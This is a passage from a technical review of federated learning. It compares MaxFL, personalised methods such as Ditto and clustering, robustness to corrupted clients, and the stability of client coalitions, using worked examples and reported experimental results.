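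The bound is too pessimistic when the means are very far apart. MaxFL then returns almost exactly one client's own estimate, moved slightly towards the other client. The move helps if the estimate was too low and hurts if it was too high, so that client is satisfied in about half of all draws and the expected satisfied share is about a quarter, whereas the plain average would satisfy almost nobody. But the satisfied client gains almost nothing, because its model barely changes.

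MaxFL can fail outright when the means are closer together. Let the true means be 1 apart, so that γ_G = 0.5, and let γ² = 0.01, which corresponds to 100 records with variance 1. The estimates will be about 0.5 from their midpoint, well short of 1.022, so MaxFL returns the average. Each client's expected error is 0.255, compared with 0.010 alone, and each is satisfied in fewer than one draw in a thousand. More data won't change this, because the estimates converge to points 0.5 from their midpoint.

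### Choosing a scale

The published objective fails here because the sigmoid has a fixed scale, but the losses depend on the units of measurement. Suppose two hospitals measure how much a treatment shortens recovery, and their averages differ by one day. In days, half the difference is 0.5, and MaxFL takes the mean of the two averages. In hours, it is 12, and MaxFL picks one hospital.

A natural fix is to divide the loss difference by a constant s before applying the sigmoid. In mean estimation, this moves the switching point from 1.022 to 1.022 · √s. Averaging stops helping two clients once half the distance between their means exceeds γ/√2. The switching point matches this threshold when s is about 0.48γ², roughly half the error variance of a local estimate. If the model settled on client 1 in the example with γ² = 0.01, the results would be as follows.

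| Method | Client 1's expected error | Client 2's expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Plain average | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| MaxFL as published | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| MaxFL with s = 0.0048 | 0.010 | 1.010 |

Rescaling protects client 1 from harm, but client 1 gains nothing from the federation and client 2 does far worse than under the average. With only two clients this dissimilar, no choice of s makes one shared model worthwhile. A shared model can help when there is a group of similar clients.

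A small s also brings back the problem that the sigmoid was meant to solve, because the curve becomes almost a step and clients far from their thresholds give the server hardly any signal to train on. It also makes chance differences between clients matter more. With s = 0.48γ², two clients with identical true means would still land on the wrong side of the switching point in about 32 per cent of draws, and MaxFL would then favour one of them instead of pooling their data.

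For neural networks there is no simple formula for the noise, so s would have to be another setting to tune. The fixed scale also matters for these models. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. If a client's threshold is close to 0, its weight is about 0.083, a third of the maximum. MaxFL is therefore far from ignoring the client, even though the model is useless to it.

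### Letting clients leave during training

Cho and colleagues tested MaxFL mainly on two image datasets, FMNIST (ten kinds of clothing) and a version of EMNIST with 62 kinds of handwritten characters. They trained small networks for 200 rounds, using 5 of 100 clients in each round on FMNIST and 10 of 500 on EMNIST. Clients had different label mixes (α = 0.5 for FMNIST and 0.05 for EMNIST). Each client set its threshold at the training loss its local model reached after 100 steps. From round 10 on, clients took part only if the global model satisfied them.

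| Method | FMNIST accuracy | FMNIST satisfied share | EMNIST accuracy | EMNIST satisfied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 43.7% | 4% | 35.2% | 2% |
| FedProx | 44.6% | 5% | 34.1% | 0.4% |
| SCAFFOLD | 39.9% | 0% | 34.8% | 0% |
| q-FFL | 29.9% | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| MaxFL | 70.9% | 37% | 57.3% | 25% |

MaxFL also did better than federated averaging on clients that had not taken part in training. On FMNIST, it satisfied 39 per cent of them with an accuracy of 74.5 per cent, while federated averaging satisfied 7 per cent with an accuracy of 43.1 per cent. On EMNIST, MaxFL satisfied 31 per cent and federated averaging satisfied 6 per cent.

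The differences in accuracy come at least partly from the rule for leaving. Four per cent of the FMNIST clients is four clients, fewer than the server's target for a single round, so federated averaging was training on very little data by the end. MaxFL optimises the same quantity that determines who stays, so it should do best in this setting. Cho and colleagues say they aimed to explore the benefits of a high satisfied share, not necessarily to compete with methods that have other goals. Most clients were still dissatisfied under every method, including MaxFL.

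q-FFL, which is meant to protect the worst-off clients, satisfied nobody on either data set. In a separate comparison, Cho and colleagues found that methods designed for fairness satisfied fewer than 1 per cent of clients, while MaxFL satisfied at least 40 per cent. Their explanation is that a model that tries to do fairly well for everyone may fail to beat any client's local model. This happened with the worst-case objective in the example with 100 hospitals.

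The thresholds might have been too easy, because 100 steps is not much training. Cho and colleagues also tried 50 and 150 steps on FMNIST, and the satisfied share in that experiment stayed at 55 per cent for MaxFL and 1 per cent for federated averaging. But 150 steps is still a short run for a hospital deciding whether to leave a federation for good. The hospital would probably train its own model until it stopped improving.

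### Corrupted clients

The shape of MaxFL's weights protects it from one kind of sabotage. Cho and colleagues had 5 or 10 per cent of the clients report inflated losses to gain influence and add random noise to their gradients. They compared MaxFL with MW-Fed, an earlier method meant to encourage participation, in which clients can gain influence by reporting higher weights to the server.

| Corrupted clients | MaxFL, FMNIST | MW-Fed, FMNIST | MaxFL, EMNIST | MW-Fed, EMNIST |
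|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 44.4% | 57.3% | 30.4% |
| 5 per cent | 70.6% | 21.3% | 56.1% | 22.2% |
| 10 per cent | 69.4% | 17.2% | 52.7% | 15.8% |

MaxFL lost at most 5 percentage points when attackers reported huge losses, because it gives almost no weight to a client that the model seems unable to serve. The test therefore used an attack that MaxFL is built to withstand. An attacker who knew the formula would instead report a loss equal to its threshold and receive the maximum weight of 0.25. Cho and colleagues say that they tested only one attack and that others are possible. Clients might also misreport their thresholds, which is a problem for any method that relies on them.

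### Who benefits from a higher satisfied share

A client that leaves the federation still has its local model, so Cho and colleagues measure preferred-model accuracy, the average accuracy when each client uses the global model if it meets the client's threshold and its local model otherwise. For this test they divided the FMNIST clients into five groups, each with two kinds of clothing that no other group had. The table gives results for clients that did not take part in training, with and without five steps of local training on the finished global model.

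| Method | Satisfied share | Preferred-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 8% | 98.53% |
| MaxFL | 55% | 98.83% |
| Federated averaging, then five local steps | 39% | 99.50% |
| MaxFL, then five local steps | 56% | 99.50% |

MaxFL satisfied nearly seven times as many clients, but the average client gained only 0.3 percentage points. If the extra 47 per cent of clients received all of that gain, each would improve by about 0.6 points. Telling two kinds of clothing apart is easy, so the local models were already almost perfect, with little room to improve. Cho and colleagues take the result to mean that MaxFL gives the server more clients without harming them.

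Satisfying 55 per cent of clients is still a good result for a single model. The five groups were about equally large, so serving only one group would have satisfied about 20 per cent of clients. MaxFL must have satisfied some clients in at least three groups, which was possible because the groups had different labels but never labelled the same image differently.

Clients do disagree in the experiment on Sent140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative. Cho and colleagues treated each Twitter user as a client and reversed the labels of 30 per cent of them, so no model could suit everyone. MaxFL satisfied 43 per cent of new clients and federated averaging 37 per cent. Preferred-model accuracy was 57.16 per cent with MaxFL and 57.05 per cent with federated averaging, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across runs, so there is no evidence that clients gained.

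Five local steps helped the clients more than changing the objective did. On FMNIST, they raised preferred-model accuracy under federated averaging by almost one point, after which MaxFL had no advantage in accuracy. MaxFL still had the larger share of satisfied clients, as the next table shows for five local steps. PerFedAvg trains the global model specifically as a starting point for local training.

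| Method | FMNIST, training clients | FMNIST, new clients | Sent140, training clients | Sent140, new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 38% | 39% | 25% | 42% |
| PerFedAvg | 45% | 46% | 24% | 47% |
| MaxFL | 55% | 56% | 36% | 55% |

For a server that needs to keep clients, a lead of roughly ten percentage points may be worth having. A client choosing between federations would care more about accuracy. A client that can use the finished model without taking part has a reason to let others do the training. Cho and colleagues raise this free-rider problem but do not solve it, since MaxFL does not require newcomers to give anything in return for the model.

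### An independent test

Yashwanth and colleagues criticise MaxFL, which they call by its earlier name, IncFL, for favouring clients whose local models already align with the global model. They say this can hurt performance when clients differ strongly. MaxFL's weights make the criticism plausible, because a client far above its threshold has little influence on the model, so the model doesn't move towards it and the client stays there. Clients that happen to be near their thresholds early on have the most influence. Which clients MaxFL ends up serving may therefore depend on the starting model and the first few rounds.

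The experiments use the moving threshold described earlier and compare the method with federated averaging when every client may refuse the global model from the start. The server keeps using the last update from any client that refuses.

| Data set and α | Accuracy, federated averaging | Accuracy, MaxFL | Participation, federated averaging | Participation, MaxFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 16.6% | 32.4% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
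| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 18.3% | 34.6% | 8.7% | 34.7% |
| FMNIST, 0.5 | 53.3% | 37.1% | 5.4% | 35.1% |
| FMNIST, 1.0 | 54.6% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 3.6% | 12.9% | 0.8% | 19.6% |

MaxFL kept more clients in four of the six settings and about as many in the other two, which supports the paper's main claim. But more participation did not reliably produce a better model. Compared with federated averaging, MaxFL had far more participants on FMNIST but was about 17 points less accurate, while on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 it had slightly fewer participants but was almost twice as accurate. These results weaken the argument that satisfying more clients improves the global model by giving the server more data. If a method keeps mainly the clients whose data already fit its model, those clients may add little that the model hasn't already learned.

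The comparison is somewhat unfair to MaxFL, because Yashwanth and colleagues, who were testing it as a rival to their own method, left out the compulsory first rounds that Cho and colleagues used. When Yashwanth and colleagues forced all clients to take part for the first five rounds, plain federated averaging at α = 0.5 rose from 16.6 to 47.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 53.3 to 77.6 per cent on FMNIST. Both of the higher figures are well above what MaxFL reached without such a start, so much of the collapse in participation seems to come from asking clients to judge a model that has barely begun to train.

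## The case for separate models

In the federation of 99 similar hospitals and one unusual one, every objective that trained one shared model left at least one hospital worse off than it would have been alone. With two models, the 99 average their estimates and the unusual hospital keeps its own, so the 99 have the same low error as under the plain average and the unusual one does no worse than alone. On this view, the mistake is to require every client to use the same weights.

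Clients with separate models can still share information. Hanzely and Richtárik give each of the K clients its own weights xₖ and charge a penalty for straying from the clients' average x̄:

minimise (1/K) · Σₖ Fₖ(xₖ) + (λ/2K) · Σₖ ‖xₖ − x̄‖²

With λ = 0 each client trains alone, and as λ grows the separate models approach the global model. Hanzely and Richtárik prove that, for any λ, the total loss of the separate models is never higher than that of the global model. But the theorem covers only the training losses Fₖ, which are always lowest at λ = 0. Sharing can still help because a client's training loss is a noisy estimate of its loss on new data. Mean estimation shows how much sharing this noise justifies.

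### The best mixture of two estimates

Take the two-hospital problem again. Each local estimate has variance γ² and the true means are Δ apart. Client 1 now uses (1 − α) · θ̂1 + α · θ̂2, and client 2 does the reverse. By the formula from Grimberg and colleagues given earlier, client 1's expected squared error is

(1 − α)²γ² + α²(γ² + Δ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best weight,

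α* = γ² / (Δ² + 2γ²)

and the error at that weight is (1 − α*)γ². With γ = 1 and Δ = 2, α* is 1/6. Each client's error is 0.83, compared with 1 alone and 1.5 under plain averaging.

The best weight, α*, is always positive. Grimberg and colleagues show that any positive weight below 2α* beats working alone and any weight above it does worse. In the example the limit is 1/3, so plain averaging, which uses 1/2, does worse than working alone. Half the best weight still gives three quarters of the possible gain, so a cautious client loses little by sharing less than the best amount.

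The gain shrinks as clients collect more data. When two clients' means are 0.5 apart and each client has 100 records with variance 1, α* is 0.037 and the error falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0096.

### What it costs to estimate the distance

To use α*, the client has to know γ² and Δ. It can estimate γ² from the scatter of its own records, but it can infer Δ only from the noisy gap between the two local estimates. The expected square of the observed gap is Δ² + 2γ², the denominator of α*, so a natural rule is to divide γ² by the squared observed gap and cap the result at 1/2. The table gives client 1's expected error for γ = 1 and normally distributed estimates.

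| Distance between true means | Alone | Plain average | Best weight, distance known | Weight from the observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.94 | 1.22 |

When the distance Δ between the two clients is 2, knowing Δ would cut the client's error by a sixth. But if the client has to estimate Δ, its error is larger than if it worked alone, because it gives client 2 far too much weight when the two estimates happen to be close together.

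Grimberg and colleagues leave open whether a rule based only on data can match the best weight. When client 1 estimates a single normal mean, any such rule that beats client 1's own sample mean at some distances between the clients' true means must do worse at others. This is because client 2's estimate, whatever its true mean, is a random number independent of the errors in client 1's records. A classical result in statistics is that no rule, even one that uses extra random numbers, can improve on the sample mean for some true means without doing worse for others.

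This result is less restrictive in two cases. If the server has many clients, it can accurately estimate how much their means typically differ and choose one degree of sharing that helps the average client, though an unusual client may still do worse. The restriction also disappears when a client estimates three or more quantities at once, because of a result by James and Stein that Grimberg and colleagues relate to model averaging. If two clients estimate 100 quantities, each with γ = 1 and a gap of 2, a James–Stein rule that sets the weight from the observed distance has an error of about 0.84 per quantity, compared with 0.83 when Δ is known.

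### Fine-tuning

The simplest way to build separate models starts where federated averaging ends.

1. The clients train a global model as usual.
2. Each client copies the finished model.
3. It takes some more gradient steps on its own data and keeps the result.

In mean estimation, fine-tuning produces the mixture above, and the number of steps sets α. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step moves the client's model a tenth of the remaining distance to its own estimate. In the example with γ = 1 and Δ = 2, three steps from the midpoint keep too much of the average and give an expected error of 1.07. Ten steps give 0.83, almost exactly the error of the best mixture. Fifty steps give 0.99, because the client is nearly back at its local model. The few local steps that helped clients in the MaxFL experiments are fine-tuning of this kind. A client has to choose when to stop, which amounts to estimating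 Δ.

### Tying each model to a global one

A penalty lets clients train for as long as they like without drifting all the way back to their local models. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have client k minimise

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w*‖²

where w* is the finished global model and v is the client's personal model. FedProx uses a similar penalty, but only to steady the training of one shared model. Ditto trains both models together.

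1. The server sends the current global model to a sample of clients.
2. Each client trains a copy of it in the usual way.
3. The client also takes a few steps on its personal model, which the penalty pulls towards the global model it has just received.
4. It returns only the change to the global copy and stores the personal model.
5. The server averages the changes.

Ditto sends the server nothing beyond what federated averaging already sends, so it works with secure aggregation. In the two-client example, λ = 1 gives the best mixture. More generally, when clients' means vary with variance τ² and the loss is half the squared error, Li and colleagues show that the best λ is γ²/τ². This value also gives the most even errors across clients.

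The table gives mean test accuracy across devices for Ditto and other methods on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. L2SGD is a method from Hanzely and Richtárik's paper. In the attacked runs, half the devices trained on corrupted labels.

| Method | FEMNIST | CelebA | FEMNIST, half corrupted | CelebA, half corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 80.4% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 53.8% |
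| Local models | 62.8% | 69.2% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% | 91.2% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| L2SGD | 81.7% | 89.9% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Ditto | 83.6% | 91.4% | 76.7% | 72.1% |

Without an attack, Ditto beats plain fine-tuning by 2.1 points on FEMNIST and 0.2 on CelebA. The global model outperforms the average local model by about 20 points on both data sets, so neither represents a federation in which averaging fails most clients. Separate models matter much more on the corrupted CelebA data, where the global model does worse than local training.

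Each device chose λ from a short list by testing on its own held-out data, and devices with fewer than four held-out examples used a fixed value. Li and colleagues also assumed that devices could tell whether an attack was strong, and gave them a different list for strong attacks.

### When choosing one extreme is enough

A server could choose between one global model and purely local ones instead of mixing them. In *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, the journal version of their earlier paper, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) examine how much this increases error. They compare each method with the minimax error, the lowest worst-case error that any method could guarantee.

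Their measure of heterogeneity, R², is the average squared distance between each client's best weights and the mean of those weights across clients, with clients weighted by how much data they hold. Suppose m clients hold N records in total, divided roughly equally. Ignoring constant factors, the expected excess losses are as follows.

| Method | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 1/N + R² |
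| Local training | m/N |
| Best that any method can guarantee | 1/N + the smaller of R² and m/N |

The switch from federated averaging to local training comes at R² = m/N, which is one over the number of records per client. For prediction tasks, the server does not need to know R. Chen and colleagues suggest training both ways and keeping whichever has the lower test error. Tasks without a test error, such as finding structure in unlabelled data, would require an estimate of R, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to get one.

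The guarantee for any single client requires every client's best weights to lie within R of the mean, so it is of little use for an extreme outlier. The analysis also does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped.

In mean estimation with many clients, mixing the global model with a client's own model reduces error by at most a factor of two compared with the better of the two, so an analysis that ignores constant factors misses the gain. A client whose mean lies at distance R from the centre has an error of about R² under the global model and γ² under its own. The best mixture has an error of γ²R²/(γ² + R²), which is at least half the smaller of those two. It is exactly half when R = γ, where choosing between the two models is hardest. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice.

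### Clustering clients

If clients fall into distinct groups, each group can train its own model by federated averaging, but the groups are hard to find without seeing the data. *FedClust* (Islam, Javaherian and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier solutions. In IFCA, the server keeps a fixed number of models. In every round, each client downloads them all and joins the group whose model is most accurate on its data. Another method starts with one group, splits it in two according to the direction of clients' updates, and repeats. IFCA needs the right number of groups in advance, and both methods need many rounds before the groups settle.

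FedClust forms the groups once.

1. Each client trains briefly on its own data.
2. It sends the server only part of its weights, mainly from the final layer.
3. The server measures the distances between these partial models and merges the closest clients into groups, step by step.
4. Each group then trains its own model.

Islam and colleagues chose to group clients by their final-layer weights after an experiment with ten clients in two groups that held different classes of CIFAR-10 images. Distances between the clients' final-layer weights clearly separated the two groups, while distances between their early-layer weights did not. The paper's largest reported accuracy gains were about 45 per cent over single-model methods and 18 per cent over other personalised methods, with 1.2 to 2.7 times less communication. Grouping by weights should work best when clients hold different classes, because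 a network separates classes in its final layer.

The server has to see each client's weights to compare them, so this approach, unlike Ditto, doesn't fit secure aggregation.

### Choosing collaborators client by client

Clustering puts every client in exactly one group. In collaborative mean estimation (ColME), each client instead chooses its own partners as its data arrive. It starts with all the other clients, or a few picked at random, as possible partners. It then puts a confidence interval around its own running mean, compares it with each partner's interval, and drops any partner whose interval no longer overlaps its own.

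*Multifold Confidence Intervals in Collaborative Mean Estimation (ColME) Using Sample Statistics* (Stanković, 2026) gives a formula for how many records two clients from different classes need before they separate. In one example, two classes of 100 clients each have means of 0.1 and 0.9, and the records have a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives about 167 records with 99 per cent normal intervals, and about 417 with the wider bounds that ColME papers often use. But averaging two clients from different classes starts to hurt after only 12.5 records. By 167 records, a client that averaged equally with one client from the other class would have an expected error of 0.172, against 0.024 alone.

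Some versions limit the damage by giving partners little weight at first and more as the wrong ones drop out. Clients that find their whole class eventually have a hundredth of the error they would have training alone.

Stanković speeds up the sorting by comparing clients' variances and the heaviness of their tails as well as their means. Each client estimates its variance from the differences between successive records. These differences do not depend on the client's mean, so clients with equal variances can pool their variance estimates even if their means differ. The extra tests help when classes have slightly different means but clearly different variances. If two classes have exactly the same mean, however, separating them discards data that would have improved both classes' estimates of the mean.

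Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, extend the idea to models trained by gradient descent. Client i trains its own model on a weighted combination of gradients from all clients. Client k's weight depends on

rᵢₖ = 1 − ‖∇Rₖ − ∇Rᵢ‖² / ‖∇Rᵢ‖²

where ∇Rᵢ is the gradient of client i's expected loss at its current model and ∇Rₖ is client k's gradient at the same point. If the ratio is zero or negative, client i ignores client k.

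For two clients estimating means 0 and 2, the gap between their gradients is the same at every w, while client 1's own gradient shrinks as its model improves. The ratio is 0.96 at w = 10, 0.56 at w = 3 and zero at w = 2. Client 1 therefore collaborates with client 2 while its model is far from its target, then trains alone. Philippenko and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 20 clients at moderate heterogeneity. Clients collaborated with everyone at first, then only with similar clients, and finally trained alone.

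Earlier weights with optimal guarantees required a known bound on how much clients differ and a preset target accuracy. Philippenko and colleagues prove that a version with all-or-nothing weights keeps the optimal rate without a target accuracy fixed in advance. But each client must compute a gradient for every client's model, or 400 gradients per step for 20 clients. That might be acceptable for hospitals but not for millions of phones. The true gradients are also unknown, so the ratios are estimates, with the same risk of error as the observed gap in the two-client problem.

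### Corrupt clients

The best amount of sharing falls as the number of attackers grows. Allouah and colleagues study clients that mix their own estimate with a server average designed to resist corrupted values. In the simulation described earlier, with a spread of 2 between clients' means, their formula gives a best weight on the average of 0.74 with no attackers, 0.59 when 100 of the 600 clients are attackers, and 0.49 when 150 are. Even with 150 attackers, clients using the best weight had half the error they would have had alone.

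In a test on two classification data sets with 20 clients, some of them attackers, moderate sharing often beat both full collaboration and training alone when data were scarce. With nine attackers, full collaboration left honest clients with less than 50 per cent accuracy, even though the server used a robust average.

In *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi (2025) study honest clients that belong to k equally common groups, with c/k corrupt clients for every honest one. Each honest client has one observation with variance 1, so estimating its group's mean alone gives an expected error of 1. They prove that, whatever method is used, an attacker can force the average honest client's error to at least about 0.2 · c/k. Their own method achieves roughly c/k when there are very many clients and the groups' means are more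 than 13.5 standard deviations apart. With ten groups of 100 honest clients and 200 attackers, these errors are about 0.04 and 0.2, so the average honest client still does much better than it would alone.

The average doesn't show which clients lose that gain. The 200 attackers are a sixth of the federation but outnumber any one group, so they can surround a few groups with false data. In Managoli and colleagues' method, the server reports how reliable each group's estimate is, and a client whose group looks compromised uses its own observation instead. Its error is then close to 1, about what it would be if it had never joined, while clients in the untouched groups get a nearly perfect estimate.

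Ditto has a similar floor in practice. When a fifth of the devices in the FEMNIST experiment sent greatly enlarged malicious updates, the global model's accuracy fell to 31.4 per cent. Ditto reached 61.3 per cent and local models 62.0, so personalisation protected the clients from the attack, but they gained nothing from federating.

### Newcomers, storage and the common model

A hospital with no records can't fine-tune a model or compare gradients. Under fine-tuning or Ditto, it can still use the global model, which was the best model available to such a newcomer in the earlier three-hospital example. Clustering gives it several models but no way to choose among them. FedClust can place a newcomer once it has enough data for a short training run, but a client with few records may be put in the wrong group.

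Storage is a problem mainly for phones. When Ditto trains both models together, a device has to keep its personal model until the server next selects it, and many phones take part only once. As an alternative, Li and colleagues suggest finishing the global model first and then training each personal model with the penalty, which requires no storage between rounds. For bowl-shaped losses, the two procedures reach the same answer. Under a strong attack on a neural network, joint training did better, probably because the personal models learned from the global model before the attack ruined it.

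Clients in small clusters gain little from the federation, and a client alone in its cluster gains nothing. A separate model protects such a client from harm, and mixing in the other clients' average helps it only slightly. In the federation of 100 hospitals, the unusual hospital does best by giving that average a weight of about 0.04, which lowers its error by 4 per cent.

Giving up the common model can also make clients more fragile. Islam and colleagues object that personalised models inherently generalise poorly and often learn badly from a single client's limited data. At the client where 90 per cent of the ambiguous smudges are 3s, a personal model that always answers 3 would be right on only 10 per cent of them if the mix reversed. The risk is greatest for hospitals that join a federation to prepare for rare cases, because training on their own past records pulls a model away from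 those cases. A Ditto client can keep both models and use the global one for unfamiliar cases, if it can recognise them.

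## The case for treating participation as a choice

Separate models limit the harm that averaging can do, but the server still decides who shares with whom, and a hospital can refuse to take part. An objective protects or satisfies clients only while they participate. Another approach therefore starts with the clients' decisions about which groups to stay in, how much data to contribute, and whether to tell the server the truth.

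### Groups that nobody would leave

An arrangement is individually rational if no client is worse off than it would be alone. This is a minimum requirement, because clients can also leave together. Donahue and Kleinberg therefore treat federated learning as a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who else is in its group. A grouping is core stable, and its groups are stable coalitions, if no set of clients could leave, form their own group and all do better. A weaker condition, individual stability, requires only that no single client wants to move, either to work alone or to join a group whose members would accept it.

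In the earlier example, two hospitals (A and B) have 5 records each and a third (C) has 25. The table lists their expected squared errors.

| Grouping | A (5 records) | B (5 records) | C (25 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The federation of all three is not individually rational, because C would do slightly better alone. Pairing B with C is individually rational but not stable, because A and B would both gain by forming their own pair. The only stable grouping pairs A with B and leaves C alone. C would like to work with either small hospital, but those two do better with each other.

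### The sample-size rule

When all clients hold the same amount of data, a single number decides whether they should federate. Suppose M clients have n records each. The records vary around each client's true mean with variance ν², and the true means vary between clients with variance σ². Averaging M estimates reduces the variance to ν²/(Mn). The bias for a given client is the difference between its own true mean and the average of all M. Its expected square is (1 − 1/M)²σ² from the client's own mean plus (M − 1)σ²/M² from the others, which adds up to σ²(M − 1)/M. So

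expected squared error = ν²/(Mn) + σ²(M − 1)/M = σ² + (ν²/n − σ²)/M

The number of clients appears only as the divisor of the last term. If n is below ν²/σ², that term is positive and shrinks with each new client, so every newcomer lowers everyone's error. If n is above ν²/σ², the term is negative and moves toward zero, so every newcomer raises everyone's error. The two-client break-even point derived earlier is a special case of this rule.

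In the earlier hospital example (ν² = 10 and σ² = 1), the threshold is 10 records. Increasing the group from three clients to ten would lower the error from 1.33 to 1.10 for clients with 5 records and raise it from 0.80 to 0.94 for clients with 25. As the group grows, both errors approach σ² = 1, because a very large federation learns the population mean almost exactly, and σ² is the typical squared difference between that mean and a client's own. A client should therefore join if its error when training alone is above σ².

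A middle-sized group is therefore never the best choice for equal clients. Donahue and Kleinberg show that below the threshold, the only core-stable grouping is a single federation of all clients, and above it, the only one is every client working alone. Exactly at the threshold, every grouping is core stable. But if clients can find out who resembles them, a cluster of similar clients can do better than either a full federation or working alone.

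The rule also applies to linear regression, with a correction when records are scarce. If each client fits D coefficients to independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1, and each coefficient varies between clients with variance σ², their formulas give a break-even point of ν²/σ² + D + 1 records. With ten coefficients and the variances above, the break-even point is 21 records instead of 10. Clients with barely more records than coefficients get very poor estimates when they train alone, so they have more reason to join.

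### Clients of different sizes

If every client has more than ν²/σ² records, working alone is the only core-stable outcome, whatever the exact sizes. Donahue and Kleinberg prove in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* that if no client has more than that, a federation of all of them is core stable for any mixture of sizes. The case is harder when some clients are above the threshold and others are below it. For two sizes, their earlier paper gives an efficient procedure that always finds an individually stable grouping, though some set of clients may still gain by leaving together.

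Larger clients leave first, because if any member of a group would do better alone, so would every member with more records. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the client with the most data gains nothing from the others and works alone. The next largest could have gained only from that client, so it leaves too, and the departures continue until no collaboration remains. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, small clients also reduce each other's variance, so the departures can stop earlier. In the three-hospital example, A and B still have a reason to stay together after C leaves.

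Letting clients mix the global model with their own makes them less likely to leave, but it doesn't always keep a federation together. Suppose three hospitals have 30 records each and a fourth has 300, with the same variances as before, and each hospital chooses its best mixture.

| Grouping | Each small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Three small ones together, large one alone | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
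| All together, mixing with the global model | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All together, weighting each hospital separately | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

No hospital would leave the full federation on its own, because mixing its own estimate with the global model always beats working alone when the weights are right. But the three small hospitals would leave together, because the large hospital supplies 300 of the 390 records, so the global model mostly reflects one hospital that may be unlike them. If each hospital can instead weight every other hospital's estimate separately, the full federation is best for everyone, since a hospital can give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero.

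### What stability costs

A stable grouping does not necessarily have the lowest total error. In their second paper, Donahue and Kleinberg weight each client's error by its number of records, as the average objective does, and compare the groupings clients would keep with the one with the lowest total error.

The best grouping is surprisingly easy to find.

1. Start with every client alone.
2. Add clients to one group in order of size, smallest first.
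3. Stop at the first client that would do worse in the group than alone. That client and all larger ones stay alone.

The procedure works because a client working alone gains by joining a group exactly when its joining lowers the weighted total. This may not hold when a client moves from one group to another and leaves a partner behind.

| Grouping | 1 record | 8 records | 15 records | Weighted total |
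|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 10.00 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 30.00 |
| 1 with 8, 15 alone | 2.69 | 1.14 | 0.667 | 21.78 |
| 1 with 15, 8 alone | 2.38 | 1.25 | 0.633 | 21.88 |

The grouping that pairs the clients with 1 and 8 records has the lowest total, but the smallest client would rather join the largest, which would also gain. Weighted by records, the client with 8 would lose slightly more from this move than the other two would gain together. A federation of all three isn't stable either, because both larger clients would do slightly better alone.

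In this example, the stable grouping's total error is less than half a per cent above the lowest possible. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that no individually stable grouping can have more than nine times the lowest possible total error. Nine is a large factor, but the two usual defaults, one federation of everybody and no federation at all, can each be arbitrarily many times worse than the best grouping. When every client has at least ν²/σ² records, the stable groupings are also the best ones. These results apply to mean estimation with one shared model per group, and a neural network gives no exact errors to compare.

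### Clients who bring only as much data as they need

A client that stays may still contribute less data than it could. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) models clients that each want to reach a target accuracy while contributing as little data as possible. In a stable equilibrium, every client meets its target, and no client could reduce its contribution while the others kept theirs fixed and still do so. In an envy-free equilibrium, no client could still meet its target after swapping its contribution for another client's smaller one.

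An envy-free equilibrium always exists, because equal contributions qualify, but a stable equilibrium may not. Suppose three clients sit in a circle, and each meets its target if either it or the client on its left contributes a record. If only one client contributes, the client on its left misses its target. If two contribute, one of them sits to the right of the other, so it can stop and still meet its target. The third client then misses its target and must start contributing, and the cycle repeats. Blum and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if contributions can vary continuously, each client's own data always help it at some minimum rate, and other clients' data help it at no more than some maximum rate.

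Stable equilibria can be very wasteful. Suppose a central client and a hundred others each need one unit of useful data. Each unit the central client contributes is worth a tenth of a unit to every other client, while the others' data are worth a tenth of a unit per unit to the central client and nothing to one another. If the central client contributes 10 units, everyone meets the target. But it needs only one unit of its own data, so it would cut back. In the stable equilibrium, each of the others contributes a full unit and the central client contributes none, even though its data are the most useful. The total is 100 units instead of 10. Blum and colleagues prove that for k clients the ratio of the equilibrium total to the smallest sufficient total can grow in proportion to the square root of k, for envy-free equilibria as well as stable ones.

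They also tested how far federated averaging is from an equilibrium. Four clients trained a network on handwritten characters, starting from a model with 55 per cent accuracy and aiming for 70 per cent each. When all four contributed fully, they all met the target by the tenth pass through the data in each of 100 runs. When one client used only a quarter of its data, it still met the target 94 per cent of the time. None of the clients reached 70 per cent alone with half of its data or less, so the client holding back depended on the others' contributions. Under MW-Fed, which shifts the work towards clients that haven't yet met their targets, that client met its target only 45 per cent of the time.

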